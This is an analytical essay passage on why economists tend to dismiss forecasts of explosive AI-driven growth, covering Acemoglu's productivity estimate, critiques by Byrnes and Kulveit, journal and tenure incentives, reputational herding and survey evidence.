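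The largest difference is in how many tasks AI could help with. Researchers who went through lists of work tasks found that AI could help with just under 20% of them. Others looked at the abilities that jobs require and estimated about 60% for the United States. Aghion and Bunel use the 60% figure, which is probably their weakest choice, because AI may have an ability that a job requires and still be unable to do the job's tasks.

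Acemoglu's 23% has a different weakness, because using it for a whole decade assumes that AI will not get cheaper. The figure comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, which found that American firms would profit from automating only 23% of vision tasks at current prices. Aghion and Bunel instead use Besiroglu and Hobbhahn's 2022 estimate that the cost of computing falls by 22% a year, which would make about half of the tasks worth automating within ten years. If costs fell by 50% a year, the share would be about 80%. Raising only the 23% to 50% would increase Acemoglu's total from 0.66% to about 1.4%.

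The savings figure depends on which experiments an economist counts. One found a 40% gain for analysts and another a 56% gain for programmers. In a third, customer service workers became 14% more productive in the first month with an AI assistant and about 25% more productive after three months. Acemoglu leaves out the programming study and averages 40% and 14% to get 27%. Aghion and Bunel average all three studies, using the later figure for customer service, and get 40%.

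Aghion and Bunel get 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year, depending on the inputs. Even the highest figure is far from explosive, but they believe the formula understates AI's effect because it leaves out AI's contribution to research.

### Whether the estimate applies to transformative AI

Acemoglu's formula could not produce explosive growth with any inputs. Suppose that AI could do every task in the economy, that employers found it profitable everywhere, and that it cut labour costs by 100%. The formula would then give:

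100% × 100% × 100% × 53.5% = 53.5% over ten years

That is about 4.4% a year if all labour is free. The formula works well for small changes, but it ignores what happens when firms can build as many workers as they like, which is the basis for expecting explosive growth. Korinek and colleagues avoid the ceiling by measuring savings on a logarithmic scale, so each halving of a task's cost adds the same amount. In their extreme scenario, TFP rises by 13.4% in six years, or about 2.1 points a year.

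The estimate is therefore nearly irrelevant to what transformative AI would do. It is relevant to whether such AI is coming soon, because it assumes that for ten years AI will be useful mainly for the kinds of tasks it helped with in studies from around 2023. People who expect transformative AI reject that assumption, and the formula does not justify it.

Acemoglu acknowledged "a huge degree of uncertainty" in Fortune (2024) and said that AI models might suddenly be able to do far more than 4.6% of tasks. In 2026 he told Lichtenberg that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which made AGI "really relevant" to productivity forecasts. He doubts that AGI is close because current models fail at work that depends on judgement or on reading a room. He has thus given a reason for his doubt and said what would prove him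 wrong. Because AI is changing quickly, his reason needs checking again with each new generation of models.

Acemoglu and Korinek disagree about how AI will progress. According to AI Frontiers, Acemoglu expects AI to remain largely limited to easy tasks, while Korinek sees difficulty as a continuous range. For example, checking an audio transcript is harder than checking a sum but easier than checking a diagnosis, so Korinek sees no obvious point at which AI should stop advancing. Both positions address the premises of explosive growth, so this is a disagreement rather than a dismissal.

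In the same interview, Acemoglu called about 80% of public discussion of AI "brainless", by which he said he meant speculative or close to fictional. Most of his examples came from arguments about capitalism and colonialism, though he also mentioned people who say AI will eliminate every job. If he meant the "brainless" remark to settle whether AI could eliminate every job, that would be dismissal, but his argument about AGI does not depend on the remark.

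### How a narrow estimate became a general one

People have often cited Acemoglu's estimate without its assumption about AI's abilities. MIT Sloan, his university's business school, presented his estimate of a GDP gain of about 1% alongside Goldman Sachs's prediction that AI would raise world GDP by 7% over ten years and McKinsey's prediction of at least $17.1 trillion a year. It called Acemoglu's figure more conservative and contrasted it with "the revolutionary changes some are predicting". Acemoglu had estimated the effect of a limited kind of AI, while people who predict revolutionary changes usually have a much more capable kind in mind, a difference that a reader of the comparison could easily miss.

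Acemoglu's own summary supports this reading. It presents the paper as an evaluation of claims about AI's large effects on the economy, and mentions that he relied on existing estimates of what AI can do. In August 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected to this in *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*. He accepts that an economist may assume that nothing much better than today's language models will appear in the next ten years. But he thinks the paper should state that assumption in its first sentence, because such models did not exist ten years earlier and many AI specialists expect big advances. The criticism is fair, though Acemoglu did acknowledge the uncertainty in his magazine article.

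Jan Kulveit describes the general pattern in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, a 2026 essay that uses Acemoglu's paper as one of its examples. He has no objection to a narrow model if the economist clearly marks where it applies. The trouble starts when blog posts and short references repeat the result without the conditions. Kulveit illustrates the danger with ten considerations that could each overturn an analysis. If the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is:

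0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

The calculation assumes that the ten are independent and that one mistake is enough to reverse the result. It also counts equally against forecasts of explosive growth, which need their own long list of conditions to hold.

Some critics responded to the paper within its own framework. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, for example, goes through the ways Acemoglu thinks AI could raise productivity, including automating more tasks and making workers better at the tasks they keep, and examines why he expects so much less than other economists.

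### Mocking words and serious arguments

*Why economists and scientists disagree on long-term growth*, a 2018 article on the World Economic Forum's website, refers to "a small but influential cult" that believes in the singularity, a point at which machines invent better machines without human help and technology advances very rapidly. Calling these people a cult is ridicule, and the writer gives no reason to think they are wrong. Yet the article is meant to persuade pessimistic economists to listen to scientists.

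The writer notes that young researchers believe basic knowledge is advancing as fast as ever, and that neither economists nor scientists have a good record of long-term prediction. He expects AI eventually to affect growth much more than it had by 2018, and calls the possible threat from artificial life "truly frightening". His insulting phrase about a cult applies to one extreme forecast, which he neither adopts nor rejects. Quoting only that phrase would misrepresent his view.

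Rinehart (2024) ridicules forecasts of explosive growth in the title of *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, but gives reasons for his view in the text. He expects AGI within his lifetime and says that even a doubling of productivity would be groundbreaking, but he doubts that AI will be adopted quickly. He cites electricity as a precedent, as well as automatic switchboards, which took nearly a century to replace telephone operators.

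One economist argues that explosive growth would require AI to be adopted without any friction, with instant permits for data centres and firms that change their methods immediately. This overstates what is needed, because a tenfold gain spread over ten years would still add about 26% a year to growth.

Rinehart also points out that in Charles Jones's models, full automation makes income infinite in a finite time, and he concludes that explosive growth "breaks the models". Some limit must stop growth before then, but the models don't determine whether it takes effect at 5% growth or at 50%. He says things go "wonky" when economists assume that AI can replace labour completely. That is a reason to distrust the models' results, but it doesn't show that AI can't replace labour. On this point he comes close to dismissing the premise, while the rest of the essay is ordinary disagreement.

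Mild language can also be dismissive. *Productivity and Employment*, a 2026 Money and Banking commentary on monetary policy, looks for the range of outcomes that "serious people consider plausible". It takes that range from the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, whose members most often expected AI to matter about as much as electricity or the car, and gave it about a one in three chance of matching the printing press. The commentary calls these claims sober and contrasts them with the "catastrophic singularity" of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A survey of several hundred experts is evidence, but the phrase "serious people" also excludes some forecasters without considering their arguments. Here it seems to exclude Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work in AI.

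### The Dallas Fed's chart

In June 2025 two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the regional banks of the American central bank, did what critics had asked economists to do. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, drew American GDP per person from 1870 to 2024 and extended it to 2050 along four lines:

- The historical trend of about 1.9% a year continues.
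- AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for ten years.
- A benign singularity lets machines produce everything, and income shoots upwards.
- Malevolent machines cause human extinction, and income falls to zero.

They wrote that there was "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either singularity. They considered the 0.3-point line more reasonable and calculated that it would make Americans only a few thousand dollars a year richer by 2050.

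Wynne and Derr disagree with the forecast and briefly cite the lack of evidence for a singularity as their reason. Little such evidence would exist before a singularity began, so its absence should lower the odds only slightly. They also give no probabilities, and "not much weight" could mean 1% or 10%.

Their central line deserves as much scrutiny as the extreme ones. Its extra 0.3 points of annual growth is the bottom of Goldman Sachs's range of 0.3 to 3.0, which has a median of 1.5. Over ten years, an extra 0.3 points makes the economy about 3% larger, while an extra 1.5 points makes it about 16% larger. A reader who knows only that the researchers considered extinction might miss how cautious they were otherwise.

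According to Moneywise, Jack Clark of Anthropic shared the chart, the Financial Times cited it, and a Deutsche Bank strategist built a client note around it. Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, called it startling and remarked that central banks rarely model the economic effects of human extinction. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, called the extreme lines "fan fiction" and objected that they were not based on any model or regression.

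Richey is right that the researchers drew the lines by hand, and they labelled the lines hypothetical themselves. But economists have built models that produce something like the upper line, so his objection applies to how the researchers made the chart, not to whether such growth is possible. When he complains that a central bank was sketching science fiction at all, he ridicules the question. Economists who leave extreme outcomes out of their charts risk being criticized for ignoring them.

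### Economists who say nothing

Most economists don't address these forecasts. Economics courses and forecasts for 2050 seldom mention AGI, which has long puzzled people who expect it within a few decades. Some of them argue that even a 20% chance of AGI in the next 30 years should dominate any discussion of long-run growth. A common reply compares AGI to fusion power, which nobody expects to dominate every energy debate before someone builds a working plant.

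An economist who says nothing about forecasts of explosive growth may doubt that AGI will come, may never have considered it, or may work on something else. Much of the profession now uses data to measure the effects of policies and events, and nobody can measure the effect of something that has not happened. Professional incentives, including what journals accept, may also discourage economists from writing about the subject. Since silence can have any of these causes, it is wrong to count it as rejection.

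Kulveit recommends suspending judgment in some cases. He thinks most economic models of a world with AGI leave readers more confused than if they had told themselves "this is hard to think about so I don't know".

A published growth forecast implies a view about whether AGI is likely, even if it never mentions AGI. A forecaster who believes AGI is unlikely can leave it out of a median forecast without misleading anyone. But leaving it out of an average, or out of the range of outcomes that a government should prepare for, treats its probability as zero. An economist who has never discussed AGI may do this without meaning to.

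### Whether studying economics is the cause

Byrnes blames economics training for leading economists to dismiss forecasts of explosive growth from AI. He says people who have seen films about robots ask sensible questions about AGI, but stop asking them after taking economics classes. He uses AGI to mean chips, software and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new trades.

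His first complaint is about the words "labour" and "capital". Economists learn to think of people as labour and of machines as capital, which labour uses. AGI is a machine, but it would act like labour in many ways, since it could learn a new job or start a business by itself. Economists who classify it as capital picture something like a better tractor.

Byrnes also thinks economists wrongly expect every market to settle at a stable price. They know that a larger workforce does not run out of useful work, and that products usually get cheaper to make as firms make more of them. He argues that both would be true of AGI. Its work would stay valuable however much AGI existed, and the cost of producing it would keep falling, so firms would always gain by building more. He compares this to humanity, which grew from a few thousand people to eight billion.

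Byrnes also objects that GDP can grow slowly while technology makes the world unrecognisable. Finally, he says textbooks concentrate on trade that benefits both sides, when a more powerful party may do better by killing the other and taking its property. He is pessimistic about what AGI would do once it was faster, smarter and more numerous than people.

Economists already have answers to much of Byrnes's criticism. Tyler Cowen, whom Byrnes singles out, has written that AI is partly labour, partly capital and partly productivity growth, and doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. A rapidly growing market can still have a price at each moment, and economists routinely study equilibria that change over time. The feedback that Byrnes describes also appears in economists' growth models, including the ones that produce 30% growth.

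The remaining dispute is mostly about resources. Critics of Byrnes's argument expect shortages of chips and electricity to push up the cost of AGI as firms build more. He replies that engineers would design around any scarce component, and that intelligence needs nothing rarer than sugar, water and oxygen, since the human brain runs on them. He may be right in the long run, but redesigning an industry takes time, and the case for explosive growth depends on timing.

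The economists Harford and Trammell make a similar point about GDP. If they are right, a low growth forecast is poor evidence that the forecaster is closed-minded. His fourth point is more about catastrophe than growth. Standard growth models leave catastrophe out, although the Dallas researchers did include extinction on their chart.

Byrnes bases his explanation on conversations with economists and on what prominent ones have written, without comparing them with similar people who never studied economics. The survey by Karger and colleagues gives a rough comparison. Economists, superforecasters and the public all doubted that very capable AI would come soon. But assuming it did come, the economists forecast slower growth for the late 2040s than either of the other groups.

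That difference would appear if training made economists slow to see what AI could do, as Byrnes suggests, but also if it taught them something true about bottlenecks and slow adoption. Explaining why economists hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. Byrnes concedes that he may be wrong about their reasons, and that people in other fields have the same blind spot. He also says he does not object to economists who agree that AGI would transform the world but do not expect it soon.

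### The habit of correcting fears about machines

Economists have spent two centuries explaining that machines do not cause lasting mass unemployment. Mary Daly, the president of the San Francisco Fed, gave the standard answer at a conference in 2024: "There's no technology I'm aware of that ever reduced employment on net." Axios' *Why AI could boost the economy faster than past technologies* (2024) quotes her while discussing the possibility that AI will change work faster than earlier inventions did, so her answer is compatible with high expectations of AI.

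Kulveit is critical of economists but sympathises with this habit. He grants that they are used to talking to members of the public who worry about jobs and have never heard the standard arguments. For example, many people assume that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so any work a machine does must be taken from a person. An economist who hears a prediction about AGI may hear the same worry in it and give the usual reply. Kulveit objects that this reply doesn't fit the new question. He wants economists to say whether the AIs in their models own property, spend money or act for themselves, because a model that treats AI as a tool already assumes the answer.

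The old reply rests on a strong record. Wynne and Derr point out that the steady growth of American incomes continued through two world wars and the Great Depression. It also continued through the arrival of electricity, the combustion engine and the computer, which people at the time considered at least as important as people now consider AI.

Aghion and Bunel forecast AI's effect on productivity growth from the effects of past technologies. As electricity spread in Europe, productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year before the First World War to 3.1% between 1921 and 1932, and then fell to 1.4%. In the United States, computers and the internet raised it from 1.4% to 2.2% between 1996 and 2007. If AI has a similar effect, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth until firms have finished adopting it.

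A record like this justifies starting with a low probability of explosive growth, though how low depends on the number of cases. Under a simple rule that Laplace proposed in the eighteenth century, someone who has seen ten major technologies and no growth explosion should give the next one a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, of causing one. Nobody can say exactly how many technologies to count, and applying the rule to AI assumes that it belongs on the list with the others. That assumption is in dispute, since no earlier machine could do research or run a company. An economist who replies "it has always been like this" has given a reason, but has not addressed that difference.

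Another defence of economists is that economics offers little insight into the extreme cases. It studies how people allocate scarce things. If everyone is dead, there is nobody to allocate anything, and if machines can make whatever people want, most of the usual problems disappear. There are no data from either world, so an economist might reasonably leave both to novelists and philosophers.

This is a good reason for not describing the end of the curve in detail, but a weaker one for ignoring the years before it. An economy growing by 30% a year would still be short of land, electricity and chips, and their prices would determine who got rich and how long the boom lasted. Governments would still have to raise taxes as wages shrank relative to the income of people who owned machines. Interest rates might rise years before the boom, as firms competed to borrow for it and households expecting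 to be richer saved less.

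## How professional norms discourage extreme forecasts

Economists may avoid forecasting explosive growth even if they expect it. A professional norm is an unwritten rule about good work that members of a profession enforce on one another, for example by publishing, promoting or ridiculing a colleague. If these norms discourage extreme forecasts, economists will publish lower figures than they would give in private, or write about something else.

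Professional norms could discourage extreme forecasts in three ways. Journal editors may reject work on explosive growth, so economists study other things. Colleagues may think less of anyone who raises the subject, so economists keep quiet. Or economists may adopt an eminent colleague's opinion without forming their own.

Only the fear of what colleagues think leads directly to preference falsification, an idea the economist Timur Kuran developed in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition of it as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". The private preference is what the person would express without social pressure. A growth forecast is a belief, not a preference, but the same pressure can distort it. For example, an economist might privately see a 20% chance of explosive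 growth but publicly call the idea absurd. The term doesn't cover economists who study the minimum wage because that work is easier to publish, or who sincerely trust a Nobel laureate's estimate.

### What journals will publish

Academic economists' careers depend heavily on five journals: the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, Heckman and Moktan (2018) examined how articles in these journals relate to tenure, following economists whom the top 35 American departments hired between 1996 and 2010. Those with three top-five articles received tenure at 4.7 times the rate of economists who had published a similar amount elsewhere, according to a summary of the same title from Heckman's research centre, CEHD.

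Some of that gap must exist because better economists write better articles. But a young economist choosing a subject will still consider whether one of the five journals would publish the result.

The Nobel laureate George Akerlof argues in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020) that the profession rewards "hard" work and therefore neglects important problems that are difficult to approach in a hard way. By "hard" he means research built on numbers and equations, as the AEA's *Financial Times features forthcoming JEL paper* (2019) explains. Explosive growth fits his argument only partly, because it suits equations well and growth theorists have written dozens of models of it, but there is no data on it.

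Akerlof's most famous paper, "The Market for Lemons", showed how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers about the quality of what they sell. A referee, one of the experts who advise editors on whether to publish, recommended that the *Journal of Political Economy* reject it because, if the paper was correct, "economics would be different". This account comes from INET's *On George Akerlof's "The Market for Lemons"*, an article from an institute that campaigns for new thinking in economics. The work later won Akerlof his Nobel Prize. Economists retell the story because he turned out to be right, and nobody collects stories of papers that would have changed economics but were wrong. Akerlof's story shows that a referee can hold a paper's importance against it, but not how often that happens.

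*Economics Peer-Review* (Siemroth 2024) surveys research on economics journals and finds ordinary obstacles to publication. Each referee has close to a veto, which makes it harder for unconventional ideas to succeed. Referees also agree with one another less than authors might hope, so the outcome is partly luck. The average time from submission to acceptance at major journals rose from about six months in 1970 to 17 months in 1999, and it has grown since. This delay matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a study of one generation of models may appear when people are using models two generations newer.

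#### Growiec's account

Jakub Growiec, a growth economist at SGH Warsaw School of Economics who also advises Poland's central bank, has written the most detailed account of trying to publish on transformative AI. His November 2025 account is about a paper he wrote with Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare possible futures with transformative AI, from abundance to human extinction. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction.) They ask how much a government acting for all of humanity would pay to avoid extinction, and conclude that even a small risk justifies heavy spending on AI safety. They also forecast explosive growth. Once machines can do all essential work, they expect output to grow about as fast as computing power, at 20 to 30% a year.

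Growiec reported that conference and seminar audiences received the paper well, with no real pushback. Editors then rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. The editors of *Futures*, a journal about the future, said the topic was outside its scope. When an editor finally sent the paper to two referees, both were hostile. They objected that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support, that the definitions were too abstract to act on, and that the assumption that an AI takeover could never be reversed was too absolute.

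The complaint about subjective probabilities would rule out research on any event without precedent, including explosive growth. Growiec also answers that the paper's main result holds even if the probability is very small. The complaint about irreversibility is stronger, because the harm from a takeover plainly depends on whether people could undo it. Growiec and Prettner defend the assumption by arguing that AI's abilities would keep pulling further ahead of people's, but Growiec's published reply was a joke about film heroes who defeat machines, which is no more an argument than calling a forecast science fiction.

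A sceptical referee could also reasonably have asked how much of the paper's result depends on its assumption that energy and other hardware will not limit output. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this assumption, and growth models often need one like it, but it leaves out the bottlenecks that many economists consider decisive.

How unlucky the seven desk rejections in a row were depends on the share of submissions that journals desk-reject. If every journal desk-rejected half of its submissions at random, a paper would have a 0.8% chance of being desk-rejected seven times in a row. The chance would be 8% if journals desk-rejected 70% of submissions, and 21% if they desk-rejected 80%. A paper that is weaker than average, or sent to the most selective journals first, would be desk-rejected more often. Authors with the worst luck are also the most likely to write about it.

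After the rejections, the paper appeared in 2026 in *Economic Modelling*, a specialist journal, according to Growiec's list of publications. He had already published another article on extinction risk from AI in 2024. Another researcher replied to his account that about ten of their own papers on transformative AI had passed peer review after many rejections, and that work on surviving a nuclear winter was even harder to publish.

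These accounts suggest that economists can publish on transformative AI, but more slowly and in less prestigious journals. An established professor like Growiec can accept that, while someone hoping for tenure at a leading department would be giving up the articles that count most. The accounts are weaker evidence about forecasts of explosive growth, because Growiec says the referees attacked the treatment of catastrophe.

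In a later comment, Growiec blamed much of the problem on unfamiliarity, writing that reviewers "hate unfamiliar setups", that editors play safe, and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish. Standard growth models can also produce high forecasts, so a preference for familiar models would not by itself favour modest ones. Referees may instead find the premise of a high forecast unfamiliar.

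Editors' decisions also affect the debate outside journals. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) objected that pessimism about AI lacked the body of peer-reviewed research that supports warnings about climate change. On the podcast EconTalk that year, the economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who feared an AI catastrophe to produce a mathematical model of it. Growiec and Prettner produced one, but several editors declined to send it for review. The lack of published research is much stronger evidence against such arguments if editors reject these papers for poor quality than if they reject them for their subject.

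### What colleagues think

Joel Becker, a former economics researcher who now works at the research organisation METR, thinks economists risk their standing among colleagues by speaking up about AI and should do it anyway. In *Economists, mobilize* (2026), he urges them to loudly encourage their colleagues to work on AI. "The cost of colleagues thinking you're a crank is clearly worth it," he writes, because the potential benefits are large and the colleagues' view will soon be untenable. He compares talking to economists about AI to arriving at Heathrow in March 2020 in gloves, masks and a protective suit, when his family laughed at him.

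In a footnote, Becker adds that he knows tenured professors at top-ten departments who "privately agree" with an argument by his colleague Tom Cunningham. Cunningham argues that AI has more than a 10% chance of surpassing people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, that this would be an unprecedented shock to society, and that economists should treat it as urgently as the Second World War or COVID. The footnote is the most direct testimony that eminent economists hold views they don't voice.

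None of that is a growth forecast. In the same footnote, Becker names Charles Jones as someone who would not disagree with Cunningham, and Jones's growth forecast for the next decade or two is modest. The probability isn't unorthodox either, since the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance by 2030. The professors' unusual opinion is that the profession should drop other work and concentrate on AI. A professor may well keep that opinion private out of politeness to colleagues who study something else.

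Becker does not say how many professors he means or what they fear. Tenure protects their jobs, so they could only lose standing, invitations or influence over hiring. They may also not want to campaign. Becker's account is second-hand and he is trying to start a movement, though he had no obvious reason to invent the detail.

Anton Korinek, who has worked on AI for about a decade, describes colleagues who did not believe in transformative AI. He told the Richmond Fed that until very recently "almost nobody took this possibility seriously" (Sablik 2025, *Anton Korinek*). He gives some of the credit for the change to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of academic economists, for being willing to "normalize" the discussion. In an interview with Columbia Economics, he also urged economists to stop treating AI that surpasses people as science fiction.

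Korinek's account supports the idea of a norm, since a subject that needs normalising must have seemed abnormal. But the norm was evidently not strong enough to ruin established economists who took up the subject. Korinek had made his name studying financial crises before he turned to AI, and he has since gained a research initiative at the University of Virginia, a seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council and a place on *Time* magazine's list of influential people in AI. It is less clear whether a doctoral student could have taken up the subject safely in 2018, and interviews miss the students who were put off.

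Some economists who expect rapid AI progress may have left academia. Becker notes that many of the most influential people writing about the economics of AI are former academics, such as Cunningham, or people who might have become academics, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tamay Besiroglu. If believers in rapid AI progress move to companies and research institutes, the economists who remain in universities will be more sceptical on average, even if nobody hides their views. AI companies also pay far more than universities, so the departures don't show that colleagues drove anyone out.

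Davis (2004), *Preference Falsification in the Economics Profession*, is the closest thing to a systematic study of economists hiding their real views, though it is not about AI. Davis sent an anonymous questionnaire to 1,000 randomly chosen members of the American Economic Association, and 373 replied. Most thought that a "good-old-boy" network influenced which articles the leading journals published, and that papers without mathematics were less likely to get in. Most also said that research in those journals was not useful to people in business. Davis concludes that many economists privately doubt the value of work that the profession officially celebrates, and keep quiet to protect their reputations.

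The survey supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Davis compares anonymous answers with the profession's official image, not with what the same people say in public, so he can't tell whether anyone was pretending. Disgruntled members probably replied more often than contented ones. One of his main results, about whether research helps government and society, reaches a majority only by counting neutral respondents together with critical ones. Davis admits that preference falsification is hard to show, because only the individual knows whether their public and private views match. There are ways to test for hidden views, but he did not use them.

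Davis also borrows Kuran's distinction between unthinkable and unthought beliefs. People cannot admit to an unthinkable belief without raising doubts about their judgement or sanity. After enough years of silence, it can become an unthought belief, which nobody even considers. Growiec's description of his colleagues fits the second kind, as he says their mental models typically don't allow for any major disruption, only slow and gradual effects. If he is right, few economists secretly expect explosive growth, but the norm could still have shaped what they think.

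### Why it can pay to be wrong with everyone else

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is better for an investor's reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modelled the idea in 1990, and economists now call the behaviour reputational herding.

In their model, some managers are able and others are not, and nobody knows which, including the managers themselves. Able managers tend to reach the same conclusion because they detect the same truth, while the others guess. A manager who disagrees with the previous one therefore looks like a guesser, so the second manager copies the first, even when the second manager's own information points the other way. If their shared decision turns out badly, each manager's reputation suffers little, because able people can be misled together.

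An economist deciding whether to talk about explosive growth may face a similar choice. Suppose she privately thinks it has a 10% chance of happening within some period. She can say so, or she can forecast 2.5% growth like most of her colleagues and not mention the possibility. The table gives invented values for how each choice affects her reputation.

| | Explosive growth happens (10%) | It does not happen (90%) | Average effect |
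|---|---|---|---|
| She says there is a 10% chance | +10 | −3 | −1.7 |
| She forecasts 2.5% like everyone else | −2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Suppose an economist is deciding whether to say publicly that AI might cause explosive growth. If she speaks and growth explodes, she gains 10 points for being right when most of her colleagues were wrong. If she speaks and it doesn't, she loses 3 because they think she is a crank. If she stays silent, she loses 2 if growth explodes, since everyone else was wrong too, and nothing if it doesn't. Speaking is better for her on average only if she thinks the chance of explosive growth is above 20%. If all economists faced these incentives, the public would hear from those who consider explosive growth fairly likely and those who consider it negligible, but not from those who put the chance at 5% or 15%.

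If tenure reduces the economist's penalty for looking like a crank from 3 points to 1, she should speak whenever she puts the chance of a boom above about 8%. If the outcome won't be known until 2050, after she has retired, the prize for being right and the shared embarrassment both shrink, but the penalty stays at 3 points. If the prize falls to 2 points and the embarrassment to zero, she should keep quiet unless she thinks a boom is at least 60% likely.

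She was not wrong in the column where no boom comes, because an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten. Her colleagues penalize her because they remember that she "predicted" explosive growth. Forecasting tournaments avoid this by scoring probabilities, often with the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a lower score is better. If her 10% is accurate, saying it earns an average score of 0.09, while saying 0% earns 0.10. The honest forecast scores better, but by so little that a slight chance of ridicule would outweigh the difference.

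Professional pressure also affects people who expect explosive growth. In an AI company where most colleagues expect growth of 10 or 20%, someone who expects 2.5% stands out, and high forecasts also please investors. Both company employees and university economists can resist the pressures they face, as Anthropic's chief economist did when he published a fairly modest estimate.

No one has tested whether reputational herding affects forecasts of AI and growth. The model shows that economists who believe there is a 10% chance of explosive growth could rationally keep that to themselves, but the profession would be just as silent in public if everyone in it sincerely believed the chance was 1%.

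### Deference to eminent economists

Some critics think that Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity discouraged other economists from contradicting it, because disagreeing with someone so distinguished requires great confidence. The IMF and the European Central Bank applied his framework to Europe. They may have done so out of deference, or simply because his formula is clear and anyone can replace its inputs.

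Growiec, who wants economists to take transformative AI more seriously, doubts that Acemoglu's paper caused the profession's lack of interest and calls it a symptom instead. His view fits the dates, since people were already complaining about economists' pessimism in 2018, six years before Acemoglu circulated his draft. Aghion and Bunel also contradicted Acemoglu within months by putting their own inputs into his formula. According to *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford told Fortune that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzled him.

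Aghion and Brynjolfsson are eminent, so their dissent is weak evidence of what a junior economist would dare to write. A well-known name helps with referees. In an experiment called *Nobel and Novice*, Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers the same finance paper, which a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw only the little-known researcher's.

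An effect that large could explain why Growiec struggled with a subject on which Charles Jones has published in a leading journal. According to Korinek's interview with Sablik, Jones has also calculated that the world should spend more than 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner likewise conclude that current spending is far too low. But Jones's papers differ from theirs in much more than who wrote them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

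Prominent economists can also make a subject respectable. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a statement warning that AI might transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Acemoglu signed it. Brynjolfsson, one of the organisers, spoke of "a notable change in the profession", according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*. After "We Must Act Now", it would be hard to argue that economists risk ridicule merely by raising the possibility of transformative AI.

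Naming a growth rate may still be risky. The statement contains no growth forecast, so a signatory could predict 3% growth for the 2030s without contradicting it. Acemoglu still doubts that AI will advance as fast as its promoters claim.

### What the same norms keep out

Norms against speculation also stop bad forecasts, and most extreme forecasts are bad. In the early 1980s the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief warned that people would lose their place in production much as horses had lost theirs to tractors. About 100 million people had jobs in the United States then, and about 160 million do now. Economists who remember such warnings have good reason to ask for more evidence than usual.

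Korinek, who shares the worry about jobs, told Sablik that economists' long habit of correcting fears about machines makes it hard for them to change course when the facts change. Explosive growth could happen without mass unemployment, but forecasts of both assume machines that can do most human work, so economists who have learned to distrust one forecast are likely to distrust the other.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay about economics training, *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, calls economists' scepticism towards grandiose claims "generally healthy" and says it makes them more correct on average. The commenter also points out that doubt about superintelligence in the next decade or so is the mainstream position almost everywhere in academia. If other disciplines share the doubt, then the five leading economics journals and the tenure system can't be its main cause.

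Scepticism about extreme claims is more useful when it responds to a paper's arguments than when it responds to its subject. Suppose economists write 100 papers making extreme claims, five of which are right. If referees examine the arguments closely, they might reject 90% of the wrong papers and only half of the right ones. About 12 papers then appear, and roughly one in five is right, compared with one in 20 before. Readers miss two or three correct papers but avoid about 85 wrong ones. If editors instead reject 90% of all such papers because of their subject, ten appear and, on average, still only one in 20 is right. The journals look just as cautious, but readers are no better informed about which extreme claims to believe.

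Growiec's referees did some of the first kind of filtering when they questioned whether a takeover would be permanent, and the editor who called the topic out of scope did the second kind. To find out which is more common, someone would have to compare how journals treat papers on transformative AI with how they treat equally theoretical papers on other subjects, ideally by the same authors. Nobody has published such a comparison, and the case that journals discriminate against the subject still depends on a few economists' accounts of their own rejections.

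## Whether forecasters say what they believe

A forecast is insincere if the person who gives it privately expects something else. Nobody can observe a private belief, but people have less reason to misstate theirs when they answer a survey anonymously, bet on the outcome, or quietly move their savings. Economists have a professional motive to understate the chance of explosive growth, and AI insiders have a commercial motive to overstate it, so both groups should face the same tests.

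### Answers without names

If many economists secretly expected explosive growth, some of them should admit it when colleagues can't see their answers. The survey by Karger and colleagues is close to anonymous in this way. Its readers see medians, ranges and unnamed quotations, whereas members of the Clark Center panels vote under their own names. The researchers knew who had written what, since they emailed people whose answers looked odd, but several of the researchers study the economics of AI and are unlikely to laugh at a high forecast.

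The median economist's forecast of 2.5% rules out a majority who expect a boom, unless they hid that belief from the survey too. It is much weaker evidence about a minority. If one economist in 20 expected explosive growth, a random sample of 69 would contain about three or four such people, too few to move the median much. The ranges are more useful here, because a quarter of economists saw at least a one-in-ten chance of double-digit growth under rapid AI progress. Those economists were evidently willing to report an extreme possibility when asked for one.

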